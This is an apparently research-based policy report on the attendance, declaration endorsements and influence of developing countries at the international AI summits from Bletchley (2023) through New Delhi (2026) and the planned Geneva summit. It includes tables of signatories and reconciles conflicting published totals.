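# Developing Countries in the International AI Summits, 2023–2026: Attendance, Demands and Influence

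## The four summits and the countries meant here

At the international AI summits, governments, technology companies and researchers discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. At or after each summit, governments have endorsed a declaration, a non-binding statement of shared aims. African, Latin American, South Asian and Southeast Asian states have attended since the first summit. Whether their presence has changed anything depends largely on what representation means.

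| Summit | Dates | Host | Co-chair | Theme | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | – | Safety of the most advanced AI | Bletchley Declaration |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | Republic of Korea | United Kingdom | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France | India | Public interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
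| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | – | People, Planet, and Progress | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
| Geneva AI Summit (planned) | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | United Arab Emirates, by the Emirati account | Bridging Innovation and Trust | – |

### From Bletchley to Geneva

The first summit was meant to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. Most of it concerns frontier risk, meaning severe harm from frontier models, for instance through help with biological or cyber attacks or through loss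 of human control. Developing countries appear in one sentence, in which the signatories "welcome development-orientated approaches and policies that could help developing countries" with capacity building, which means help with the skills, institutions and infrastructure a country needs to develop, use and govern AI.

The Seoul summit was first planned as a small interim event. On the first day at Bletchley, the UK government announced in *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) that Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months and that France would host the next in-person summit. The Korean event grew to two days. Leaders of ten countries and the EU met on 21 May 2024 and adopted the Seoul Declaration and a statement on cooperation in safety science. Ministers from a wider group met the next day and adopted their own statement. All three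 texts are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders backed AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks (some governments have since renamed theirs). They also made innovation and inclusivity goals of the summit series alongside safety. The ministers' statement matters most for developing countries, because none of them was among the ten. In it, the ministers promised to involve them in joint research and the training of specialists.

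France broadened the summit's subject and invited more participants. They came from over 100 countries, according to the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and India co-chaired. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists five themes in the Paris text, including public interest AI, the future of work and global governance. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the text.

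In Paris the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced that the next summit would take place in New Delhi. Official Indian sources give different dates for it. The Embassy of India, Kathmandu, advertised 19–20 February 2026, while Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 18–19 February. The wider event ran from 16 to 20 February, according to Middle East AI News's *Gulf states head to India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), and the narrower dates probably refer to the high-level sessions. The summit's declaration consists of voluntary principles under seven headings, which the drafters called "chakras", according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026).

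New Delhi was the first summit of the series in a country of the "global majority", and the first that people could attend without an invitation, as Alanoca and Okolo (2026) note in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*. They put recorded participation at 600,000 people, against just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. Most of these visitors took no part in talks between governments, so the figures are a poor guide to how much any state was heard. Alanoca and Okolo describe the meeting as a continuation of Paris that moved further away from governance and safety and towards innovation and national AI champions, and they object that civil society had no place in the main discussions.

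As of December 2026, the next summit is due to take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity "for all" and the trustworthy and safe use of AI, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss minister in charge, Albert Rösti, wants to stress the participation of developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit. It will also co-chair the Geneva summit, according to an Emirati state news agency report carried by Sharjah 24, *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). The Swiss government mentioned no co-chair when it presented its plans in August.

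### A series without a charter

The AI summits have no treaty, no secretariat (a permanent administrative office) and no membership. International conferences usually grow out of a treaty that sets up a secretariat, which then convenes meetings for a known list of members, as happens with the annual UN climate conferences. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo that drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, describes an improvised sequence that can fairly be called "host-driven", because the host decides whom to invite and makes the final decision on the agenda. According to the memo, the focus of each summit has largely followed the host's national priorities.

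This both helps and hurts developing countries. France could expand the summit from about thirty countries to more than a hundred because there was no accession procedure to delay it. But attending one summit does not entitle a government to a seat at the next, and a new host can drop a subject that the previous host put on the agenda.

The choice of host is just as informal. Korea and France had agreed to host by the time the Bletchley summit opened. Switzerland volunteered in January 2026, after preparatory work with India and with its funding already secured, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), but it left the final decision to the New Delhi summit. There the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, told heads of state and ministers that his country was ready, Swissinfo (2026) reported. A volunteer needs staff and money, and the main event in Geneva will cost around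 6 million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Switzerland can cover that from existing budgets, but many low-income countries would struggle to.

More formal rules would not necessarily help developing countries. Velasco and colleagues proposed splitting the series into two tracks. A core group would negotiate on advanced AI and choose future hosts from its own ranks, while a broader set of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public interest. Countries would qualify for the core based on criteria such as national AI capability, concentration of expert talent and experience of regulation. The memo lists sixteen potential members: the European Union and five of its states (France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands), the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia, China, India,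 Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None is African or Latin American. The case for the proposal is that small groups reach agreements more easily, and that countries with fewer resources already have a place in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly. Velasco and colleagues also urged the summits to include perspectives from the Global South, but under their scheme most developing countries could not have hosted until they met the criteria for the core. No government has to follow the memo, but the proposal suggests that the lack of rules is only part of what keeps poorer states at the margin, because rules based on capability would also keep them there.

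The host cannot make a government send its president rather than a junior minister, and it cannot make anyone sign the summit declaration. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the one at the summit in France.

### The counting rule

The governments at Bletchley and Seoul used the term "developing countries" without defining it. Here it covers the states of Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, with Singapore shown separately. It excludes China and the Gulf states. Under this definition, the Bletchley list includes eight developing countries: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda.

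This report classifies countries by region, so it counts Chile, Uruguay and Seychelles as developing countries even though they are high-income. An income test would exclude them, but it would also change the totals whenever a country crossed the threshold and split regional groups that take positions together. The regional rule gives a slightly higher count. Under an income test, the Bletchley figure would be seven, because Chile would be excluded.

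Singapore is harder to classify. It lies in Southeast Asia, but it is rich, and Velasco and colleagues placed it in their proposed core. It was also the only state from any of the four regions in the small leaders' groups at Bletchley and Seoul, where the count of developing countries matters most. Including Singapore would raise that count from zero to one in each group.

China often presents itself as a developing country in international negotiations, but it is one of the few countries whose companies build models near the frontier, so its interests at a summit on such models differ from those of Kenya or Bangladesh. The Gulf states can invest heavily in AI, and one of them will host the 2028 summit. The regional rule also leaves out Central Asia and the Pacific islands, which many other definitions would include. North African states such as Egypt and Morocco count as African.

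"Global South" and "Global Majority" are political names for roughly the same set of states, and speakers often choose them to make a point about power. They appear here only in quotations, proper names and accounts of how someone frames an argument.

Organisations need to be counted separately from countries. The Indian government's total for the New Delhi Declaration was 88 at first and rose to 91 after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. Both totals combine countries with international organisations, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) shows. If the African Union Commission, the executive secretariat of the African Union, endorses a text, that counts as one organisation's endorsement and does not make the union's 55 member states signatories.

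### What representation can mean

Officials who call a summit inclusive usually mean that many countries attended. Velasco and colleagues describe a wider range of involvement, from attending and observing, through contributing to discussions, to directly negotiating and endorsing the final agreement. For developing countries, it helps to distinguish between attending, endorsing a text, shaping that text, and receiving something as a result. A country can do any of the first three without the others, and it can do all three and still receive nothing.

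A country counts as present if it had a delegate at the summit, even if it did not take part in every meeting. On the second day at Bletchley, leaders of ten countries and the EU met the heads of AI companies and agreed a separate statement on testing models, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). The statement's list of participants includes none of the eight developing countries that attended the first day.

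Endorsing a text is the easiest of the four to count, but it is an imperfect guide to attendance. New Zealand was not among the countries at Bletchley but joined the declaration almost a year later. A country can also attend without endorsing the text. Velasco and colleagues write that the same 28 participants came to Seoul, yet Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from the ministers' statement, and Mexico and New Zealand are new. The programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) had 30 countries in the ministers' session, which matches the original 28 plus the two newcomers. So Brazil may well have attended in Seoul without endorsing the statement.

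Shaping a text is much harder to observe, because most of the drafting happens before anyone arrives. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, officials in Brussels sent EU delegations the statement "to be adopted" there, with a note that only the title had changed slightly (Council of the European Union, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). The note suggests that a government which first saw the text in Paris was too late to change much, though it does not prove that the wording was closed. Good evidence of influence would be a draft that changed after a country objected, or a demand recorded before the summit that later appears in the agreed wording. A friendly sentence about developing countries is weak evidence by itself, since a host can write one without being asked.

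A country receives something when resources or authority actually reach it, meaning money, training, a seat on an expert body, or compute (the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run AI models). The early summit texts contain little of this. At Seoul, ministers recognised "the need to strengthen international cooperation" in research and talent development, including with developing countries, but they committed no sum, set no date and named no body that would have to deliver. They did set a target date for work on frontier risk, as they hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risks ready before the summit in France.

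## How countries were invited and which rooms they sat in

The host of an AI summit chooses which countries to invite and whether to ask for a head of government or a minister. It then divides the sessions, often so that a small group meets apart from the rest, and circulates a draft of the text it wants everyone to endorse. A developing country can lose influence at any of these steps.

### The guest list at Bletchley

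Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who helped to plan the British summit, wrote in October 2023 that about 100 people would attend, because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused discussion. The places would go to ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The UK government counted about 150 attendees over the two days.

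The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the guests would be a small number of countries, companies and experts who had "already done thinking in this area", a criterion loose enough to let the host invite almost anyone. Eight developing countries attended. South Africa, Argentina, Bangladesh and Vietnam did not, either because the UK did not invite them or because they declined.

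The list of countries was still changing just before the summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a page last updated the day before the meeting, includes New Zealand but not Chile among the confirmed attendees, while the declaration issued the next day includes Chile but not New Zealand. The guests from outside government came overwhelmingly from rich countries. Of the 46 academic and civil society bodies on the page, only two, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, were from developing countries. The Nigerian organisation Rise Networks is listed among the companies. Ministers from countries such as Kenya and Indonesia therefore sat in roundtables where most of the outside experts came from Britain and North America.

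All the countries took part on the first day. In the UK government's programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the British technology secretary opened the meeting, followed by comments from "nations at the frontier of AI development". Eight roundtables came next, four on risks and four on what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. Only one roundtable covered global inequality, alongside election disruption, bias and crime. According to the UK government's summary, participants did point out that developing countries may lack the technology to build AI but will still feel its effects. Equity comes last in the summary's list of eight ideas for later summits.

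### The smaller room on day two

On 2 November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held two small meetings while his ministers chaired parallel sessions for everyone else. The first, on priorities for the next five years, was to include the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the United Nations, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023). AI companies, academics and civil society were to join the second, on testing models before release. Neither planned line-up included a developing country.

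The same goes for the day's safety-testing statement, backed by the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, mistakenly wrote that Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed this commitment on testing before deployment, probably confusing it with the Bletchley Declaration, which all three endorsed.

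The difference matters because leaders in the smaller room dealt with the more concrete business. They agreed that governments should increasingly ensure that outsiders test frontier models developed in their countries, before and after deployment. They planned to develop shared testing methods and to pass results to other countries where a model would be deployed, where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". People in most developing countries use models built elsewhere, so under this plan their governments would learn the results if the testing governments chose to share them. The participants also said they would, "as appropriate", look to support testing capabilities "with developing country partners", but they named no partner or budget.

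Alliances explain the membership of the small group better than the location of AI developers does. The group consists of the G7 countries and the EU, plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore, and the American broadcaster VOA quoted a description of them as countries "with shared values". The ten companies in the UK government's statement were American, apart from Google DeepMind in London and Mistral in France, so seven of the ten countries had no company among them. The argument that testing concerns the states where developers are based would therefore exclude most of the group as well as Rwanda, which has no frontier developer to test.

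The published list may be incomplete. VOA reported that China took no part in the second day of talks, but according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), the Chinese vice minister Wu Zhaohui attended closed-door leaders' meetings that day, which nobody publicly acknowledged at the time. If so, the British hosts could admit a country that was not on the list when they thought it mattered enough to frontier AI.

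The parallel sessions gave more attention to the concerns of developing countries but decided less. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries by the chairs, describes one session that covered the use of AI against poverty and in humanitarian crises, food supply and health care. The summary of another session records that cooperation should be inclusive "so that we do not leave anyone behind". The only practical step recorded was a request that countries nominate representatives to the advisory panel of a planned scientific report, which gave every country on the Bletchley list a way to take part in later work.

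### Two sessions in Seoul

Korea and the UK largely reused the Bletchley guest list for the Seoul summit six months later, and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The leaders met by video, and the ministers met in person the next day.

The leaders' group carried over unchanged from the testing statement, so it again had no developing country. Besides backing AI safety institutes, the leaders promised in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in discussions of AI governance. Few of those stakeholders could attend the session where the leaders made this promise. An annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), refers back to the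 testing statement of the "Bletchley Leaders' Session".

Twenty-seven countries and the EU backed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Eight of the countries are developing: Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. According to the statement, the ministers took the leaders' three priorities from the day before (safety, innovation and inclusivity) and looked for "actionable items to implement them".

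Still, the wider meeting in Seoul, held among ministers, had more to do than its counterpart at Bletchley. The plans to identify thresholds for severe risk and to share evaluation datasets between safety institutes "or other relevant institutions" both came from the ministers. They also recognised that testing methods need to account for cultural and linguistic diversity. This was useful to countries whose languages AI models handle badly, although any government that wanted a model tested in Swahili or Tagalog would still have needed an institution to do it.

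It is unclear how many of the eight sent a minister to Seoul. Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT* reports that 19 countries attended, well below the number that endorsed the statement. It lists 17 names, including the EU, and only India, the Philippines and Rwanda are from the developing group. That leaves room for at most three of the other five, so if the count is right, at least two of the eight endorsed the text without attending. The Philippines sent a full minister, technology secretary Ivan John Uy, according to Jocelle Batapa Sigue's *DICT Philippines Participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

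### When almost everyone can come

France and India gave up the short guest list. The attendance figures rose so fast that they stopped measuring the same thing.

| Summit | Countries | People | Top-level session | Developing countries in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 28 and the EU | About 150 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul | 27 and the EU endorsed the ministers' statement; 19 reported present | – | Leaders of the same ten countries and the EU, by video | None |
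| Paris | Participants from over 100 | Over 1,000 | Leaders' plenary, several dozen heads of state | India as co-chair, and others |
| New Delhi | 100 to 118 | About 600,000 | Leaders' sessions, about 20 leaders | India, Brazil, Bhutan, Sri Lanka and others |

The figure of "over 100 countries" in the Paris summit statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada also published, covers all participants, including companies, researchers and civil society as well as government delegations. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a decision to "go big" that suited France's wish to attract investment but made consensus much harder to reach.

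Because Paris had so many guests, an invitation meant less than it had at Bletchley, and a place in the preparations mattered more. In a note to its EU partners, the Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024), France reported that groups of governments, companies and civil society had been working since June 2024 on proposals under the five summit themes. A special envoy, Anne Bouverot, reported regularly to a steering committee that included governments "from all continents", which could mean as few as one per continent. The governance group met for seven months and had 29 states, according to its two chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. That was about as many countries as attended the whole Bletchley summit, but less than a third of the countries at Paris.

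Australia used both routes. It belonged to the steering committee and the working groups, according to *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The senior officials in the department's photograph from Paris are a deputy secretary and the ambassador to France. A president who came only for the final two days outranked them but probably had less effect on the text. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists an open forum on 10 February, followed by a dinner at the Élysée and a meeting of heads of state and government on 11 February. It describes the purpose of the leaders' plenary as sharing the summit's "key deliverables", which suggests that most of them already existed.

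Indian officials gave different counts of the countries at the New Delhi summit. The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said there were 118, according to The Statesman's *‘First AI summit in Global South,’ says Vaishnaw* (2026). The foreign ministry spokesman, Randhir Jaiswal, said that 100 countries were represented, with 20 world leaders and 45 delegations at ministerial level, according to Asianet Newsable's *India AI Impact Summit a grand success, says MEA's Randhir Jaiswal*. *Highlights from the AI Expo and Summit* (2026), in the government magazine New India Samachar, reported 60 ministers, which is consistent with Jaiswal's figures if some delegations brought more than one. By his figures, at least 35 countries sent neither a leader nor a minister, and the number is higher if the 45 ministerial delegations include some that were led by world leaders.

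Several developing countries sent senior leaders, including Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Capital FM's *Modi hosts global leaders as India AI Impact Summit opens* named the vice presidents of Guyana and Bolivia, and IANS's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 Official Banquet* (2026) showed the prime minister of Bhutan and the president of Sri Lanka at the leaders' banquet. None of those four countries had attended Bletchley or been listed in the Seoul ministers' statement. This was a change from the first two summits, where no developing country was in the top-level room.

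Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the organisers kept civil society out on the day Modi spoke, when heads of state and senior executives were present. They call the general pattern a "participation paradox", in which hosts invite more outsiders to speak on panels but leave them out of decisions. Their complaint concerns activists and academics, but it could apply equally to a junior official from a small state who speaks on a panel and never sees the draft.

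### Late drafts, short notice and small ministries

Governments did not all get the same chance to work on the texts. For Paris, EU member states discussed drafts in a Brussels working party on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and could send written comments, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The European Commission, which was negotiating for the EU, submitted a final version on 4 February that reflected their feedback. Even a small EU state therefore had three meetings at which to object and a large institution to raise its objections with France. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January, less than two weeks before the summit. A government without such a bloc had to read each version with its own staff and had only days to deal with late changes.

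India was even more guarded with its text. On 20 February 2026, the day the organisers had planned to publish the declaration, Vaishnaw said it had more than 70 signatories and declined to describe its contents. He was delaying publication by a day to "maximise the number", according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). Delegations that had signed had presumably read the text, but because it was not public, researchers and journalists in their countries could not have told them what was missing. The delay and India's willingness to add names afterwards did make endorsement easier for governments with slow procedures. The last three countries joined only after the summit had ended, according to Lokmat Times' *New Delhi declaration on AI Impact signatories reach 91* (2026). By then, a country could endorse the text without having attended any of the meetings,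 but it could no longer hope to change it.

Staff is probably the tightest limit. A ministry with two or three officials working on AI, who also cover the United Nations and their own country's legislation, could not have followed five Paris workstreams for eight months. Velasco and colleagues point out that a permanent secretariat would reduce this burden for countries with limited resources, and they want the series to choose each host two years ahead. Countries have been getting more notice as the gaps between summits have grown, from about six and a half months between Bletchley and Seoul to nearly nine between Seoul and Paris and twelve between Paris and New Delhi. The gap before Geneva will be sixteen months.

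Travel is a more familiar obstacle. Hosts could reduce it with video links, but so far these have mostly helped the governments that needed them least. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were due to join Sunak's small group by video, and the leaders at Seoul met online, while the ministers' session that included developing countries took place in person. Visas are a smaller problem for ministers, who usually travel on diplomatic passports, than for the experts who might advise them. Most African and South Asian citizens need a visa for Switzerland, unlike most Latin Americans. Hickok and colleagues think participation from the global majority, especially by civil society and academics, might drop in Geneva unless organisers make a dedicated effort, and that paying for travel will not be enough.

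### Other ways to choose participants

Velasco and colleagues compare several ways of drawing up the guest list. Letting the host decide is quick and flexible, but they think it leads to inconsistency and the appearance of favouritism. For developing countries, the result depends almost entirely on who is hosting, as the difference between Bletchley and New Delhi shows. A milder version would have the host consult the previous and next hosts. For Geneva, Switzerland would consult India and the United Arab Emirates, so India would have a say over the guest list for that summit but not for the following one.

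Fixed membership would give a country the right to return regardless of who hosts, which would matter a good deal to a ministry deciding whether to train someone for the job. The difficulty is choosing the criteria. Population or the number of AI users would bring in India, Nigeria and Indonesia, while the capability-based criteria that Velasco and colleagues suggest would bring in India and few others. In a blended model, a permanent core would meet with guests chosen by the host. Developing countries would then mostly be guests, roughly as they were at Bletchley and Seoul, except that the core would now be official.

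Open access removes the problem of who gets invited and would suit the many small states that no host would shortlist. Velasco and colleagues warn that it could lead to weak texts and slow decisions. Another risk is that powerful governments lose interest and settle matters elsewhere. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS they were considering calling for an end to the summits because of the lack of tangible results. Equal access would be of little value if the United States and the large European states stopped taking the summits seriously.

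Regional seats look more promising for developing countries. Velasco and colleagues mention regional representation only as a possible addition to open access, but a host could also use it for a small leaders' session. A session of twenty might include two African, two Latin American and two Southeast Asian governments. The group would remain small enough to negotiate, and countries outside it would have someone to send their objections to. Each region would first have to agree on who speaks for it and what to say, which is hard when Kenya's interests in AI differ from Chad's. The G20 solved part of this problem in 2023 by admitting the African Union as a member. An AI summit host could do the same without a treaty, but no rule would require later hosts to keep the seat.

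## Which developing countries signed the summit declarations

The host can choose which governments to invite, but each government decides whether to endorse the text. Forty developing countries have endorsed at least one of the four main summit texts, and five have endorsed all four.

The counts below come from official lists. The Bletchley count uses the list in the UK government's copy of the declaration. The Seoul count uses the countries named in the AI Seoul Summit's ministerial statement, because no developing country signed the leaders' declaration. The Paris count uses the corrected list in the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), which France issued on the closing day. The New Delhi count uses the list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the text. Percentages are shares of the countries on each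 list, excluding organisations.

| Region | Bletchley | Seoul (ministers) | Paris | New Delhi | UN members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 (11%) | 3 (11%) | 7 (12%) | 12 (13%) | 54 (28%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 (7%) | 2 (7%) | 4 (7%) | 13 (14%) | 33 (17%) |
| South and Southeast Asia, without Singapore | 3 (11%) | 3 (11%) | 4 (7%) | 10 (11%) | 18 (9%) |
| All developing countries | 8 (29%) | 8 (30%) | 15 (26%) | 35 (39%) | 105 (54%) |
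| Singapore | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other countries | 19 | 18 | 42 | 54 | 87 |
| All countries | 28 | 27 | 58 | 90 | 193 |
| Organisations | EU | EU | EU, African Union Commission | EU, International Fund for Agricultural Development | – |

### More signers, but not at first a larger share

The number of developing countries that signed nearly doubled from Seoul to Paris, but their share of signatories fell from 30% to 26%. This was because the number of EU signatories rose from five to all 27 members, which outweighed the additions from Africa, Latin America and Asia. All 27 also endorsed the New Delhi text, so the EU added no new signatories there. The list grew by 32 countries from Paris to New Delhi, and developing countries accounted for 20 of that increase.

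EU members tend to endorse these texts together. If they are excluded, developing countries make up 36% of the countries at Bletchley and Seoul, 48% in Paris and 56% in New Delhi. On that measure, opening the guest list in Paris gave developing countries a larger share, which the large European turnout hid. But there is no good reason to ignore 27 sovereign states altogether, and even 56% is below developing countries' 63% share of UN members outside the EU.

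Latin America and the Caribbean account for about three quarters of the rise in share since Seoul. Africa's share has risen by about a percentage point at each summit, and South and Southeast Asia's share was the same in New Delhi as in Seoul.

African countries account for almost the whole shortfall in New Delhi relative to UN membership. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries endorsed the text, compared with 13 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean and 10 of 18 in South and Southeast Asia. The South and Southeast Asian share of the list was slightly above the region's share of UN seats. A lack of interest in AI is an unlikely cause of Africa's low share, because AI Expo Africa's copy of the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), agreed in Kigali in April 2025, lists 52 African states among the signatories. The only African UN members missing from that list are the Democratic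 Republic of the Congo and Tanzania, and Tanzania endorsed the New Delhi text.

Different regional boundaries would barely change the counts. UN statisticians place Iran in Southern Asia, and including it would add one country to the New Delhi count and none to those for earlier summits.

### Regular and occasional signers

| Texts endorsed | Developing countries |
|---|---|
| All four | Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda |
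| Three | Brazil (not Seoul), Mexico (not Bletchley), Nigeria (not New Delhi), Philippines (not Paris) |
| Paris and New Delhi | Cambodia, Morocco, Senegal |
| Paris only | Djibouti, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay |
| New Delhi only | Bangladesh, Bhutan, Bolivia, Botswana, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Guatemala, Guyana, Maldives, Mauritius, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nepal, Paraguay, Peru, Seychelles, Sri Lanka, Suriname, Tanzania, Trinidad and Tobago |

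Being on the first two lists is weak evidence of a country's persistence, because Korea and Britain largely reused the Bletchley guest list for the second summit. Endorsing the Paris and New Delhi texts is better evidence, since almost any government could choose whether to attend those summits. Chile, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda endorsed both. India did too, but it could hardly have refused, having co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the one in New Delhi.

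Nigeria is the only country that endorsed the first three texts but not the New Delhi declaration. It had been closely involved in Paris, where a footnote to the Élysée's first version of the statement lists it as one of nine founding members of a public interest AI initiative. The other four developing countries among the nine (Chile, India, Kenya and Morocco) all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The Philippines did not endorse the Paris statement but signed again in New Delhi.

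Developing countries that endorsed the Paris text were far more likely than other signatories to be missing from the New Delhi list a year later. Five of the 15 were missing (Djibouti, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand and Uruguay), compared with two of the 43 other countries (Monaco and the Vatican). This matters because the summits have no secretariat, so the governments that return each time are most likely to remember what countries promised at the last one.

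The new signatories also reflect the host's diplomatic ties. Seven developing countries first signed in Paris, and four of them (Cambodia, Djibouti, Morocco and Senegal) were once under French rule. Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal and Sri Lanka, all neighbours of India by land or sea, first signed in New Delhi. Pakistan, India's rival, has signed none of the declarations, nor have Vietnam and Malaysia. Some countries may therefore have signed as much out of courtesy to the host as because of their views on AI. If so, some of those that signed in New Delhi may not sign in Geneva.

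### Why the published totals differ

New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, the only change to the list of signatories since the summit. This brought the list to 29 countries and the EU, and lowered the share of developing countries from 29% to 28%.

The Paris total is the least clear, with published figures ranging from 58 to 64, partly because the French presidency released inconsistent lists. The first English version that the Élysée gave to the press had 73 numbered entries. It listed Estonia twice and omitted Cambodia, so its 58 country entries covered only 57 countries. The other 15 entries were organisations, including UNESCO, the French university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. The French version of the same date added Cambodia, removed the second Estonia and kept only two organisations, the EU and the African Union Commission. The copy published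 by the Prime Minister of Canada has the same 58 countries and two organisations.

The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) is therefore right that 58 countries signed on the day. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* gives 60 countries, but that is the total number of names on the list, including the two organisations.

The higher figures probably reflect late additions. The Élysée said that more countries might sign in the hours after the event, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives the clearest of the later totals, with 63 signatories made up of 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS also gives 61, but its figure covers "countries and regional blocs" together, which would mean fewer countries. Reporters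 Without Borders counted 62 signatories, possibly while names were still coming in, in a text carried by the Press Council of South Africa's *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*. HRD, a human resources magazine, gives the highest figure, 64, in *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, but the same article also gives the total as 60.

Probably 58 countries had signed the Paris declaration by the closing day, 11 February, and 61 signed in the end. Developing countries made up between 25% and 30% of the final signatories, depending on how many of the three later additions were developing countries, so their share was no higher than in Seoul. Individual names may also have changed after the closing day, so the Paris entries for single countries, such as South Africa, refer to the list of 11 February.

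The New Delhi totals are easier to reconcile, because they are mostly the same list at different dates. The first 88 endorsers were 86 countries and two international organisations, according to The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026). IANS reported that three more countries had joined by 24 February, which brought the total to 91. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU, which matches the number of countries in that total but leaves out the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The foreign ministry lists 92 endorsers, made up of 90 countries and the two organisations. It is unclear which country joined last, and New India Samachar (2026) still gave the total as 91 in its issue for the second half of March.

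These late additions slightly raised developing countries' share of the signatories. All three countries that joined by 24 February are developing. Developing countries made up 36% or 37% of the first 86 signatories, depending on which country joined last.

A more serious error concerns the balance between rich and poor countries. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) reports that 75% of the New Delhi signatories were from the Global South and 35% from the Global North, which adds up to 110%. Changing the first figure to 65% or the second to 25% would correct the total, but neither change fits the official list. Even a very broad definition of the Global South, which adds China, the Gulf states, Iran, Central Asia, Fiji and Singapore to the 35 developing countries, gives only 46 of 90, or 51%. The think tank also describes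 all 88 signatories as nations, although two were organisations.

### What a signature shows

The four lists record slightly different acts. The names under the Bletchley Declaration follow the words "The countries represented were", and the UK government used the same list in its press release about who was attending. On paper, therefore, attending and endorsing were the same, and there was no separate list for countries that attended but had doubts. The Seoul ministers are named in the opening sentence of their statement. The Paris list is of "signatory countries", and the Indian list is of "endorsing" countries and organisations.

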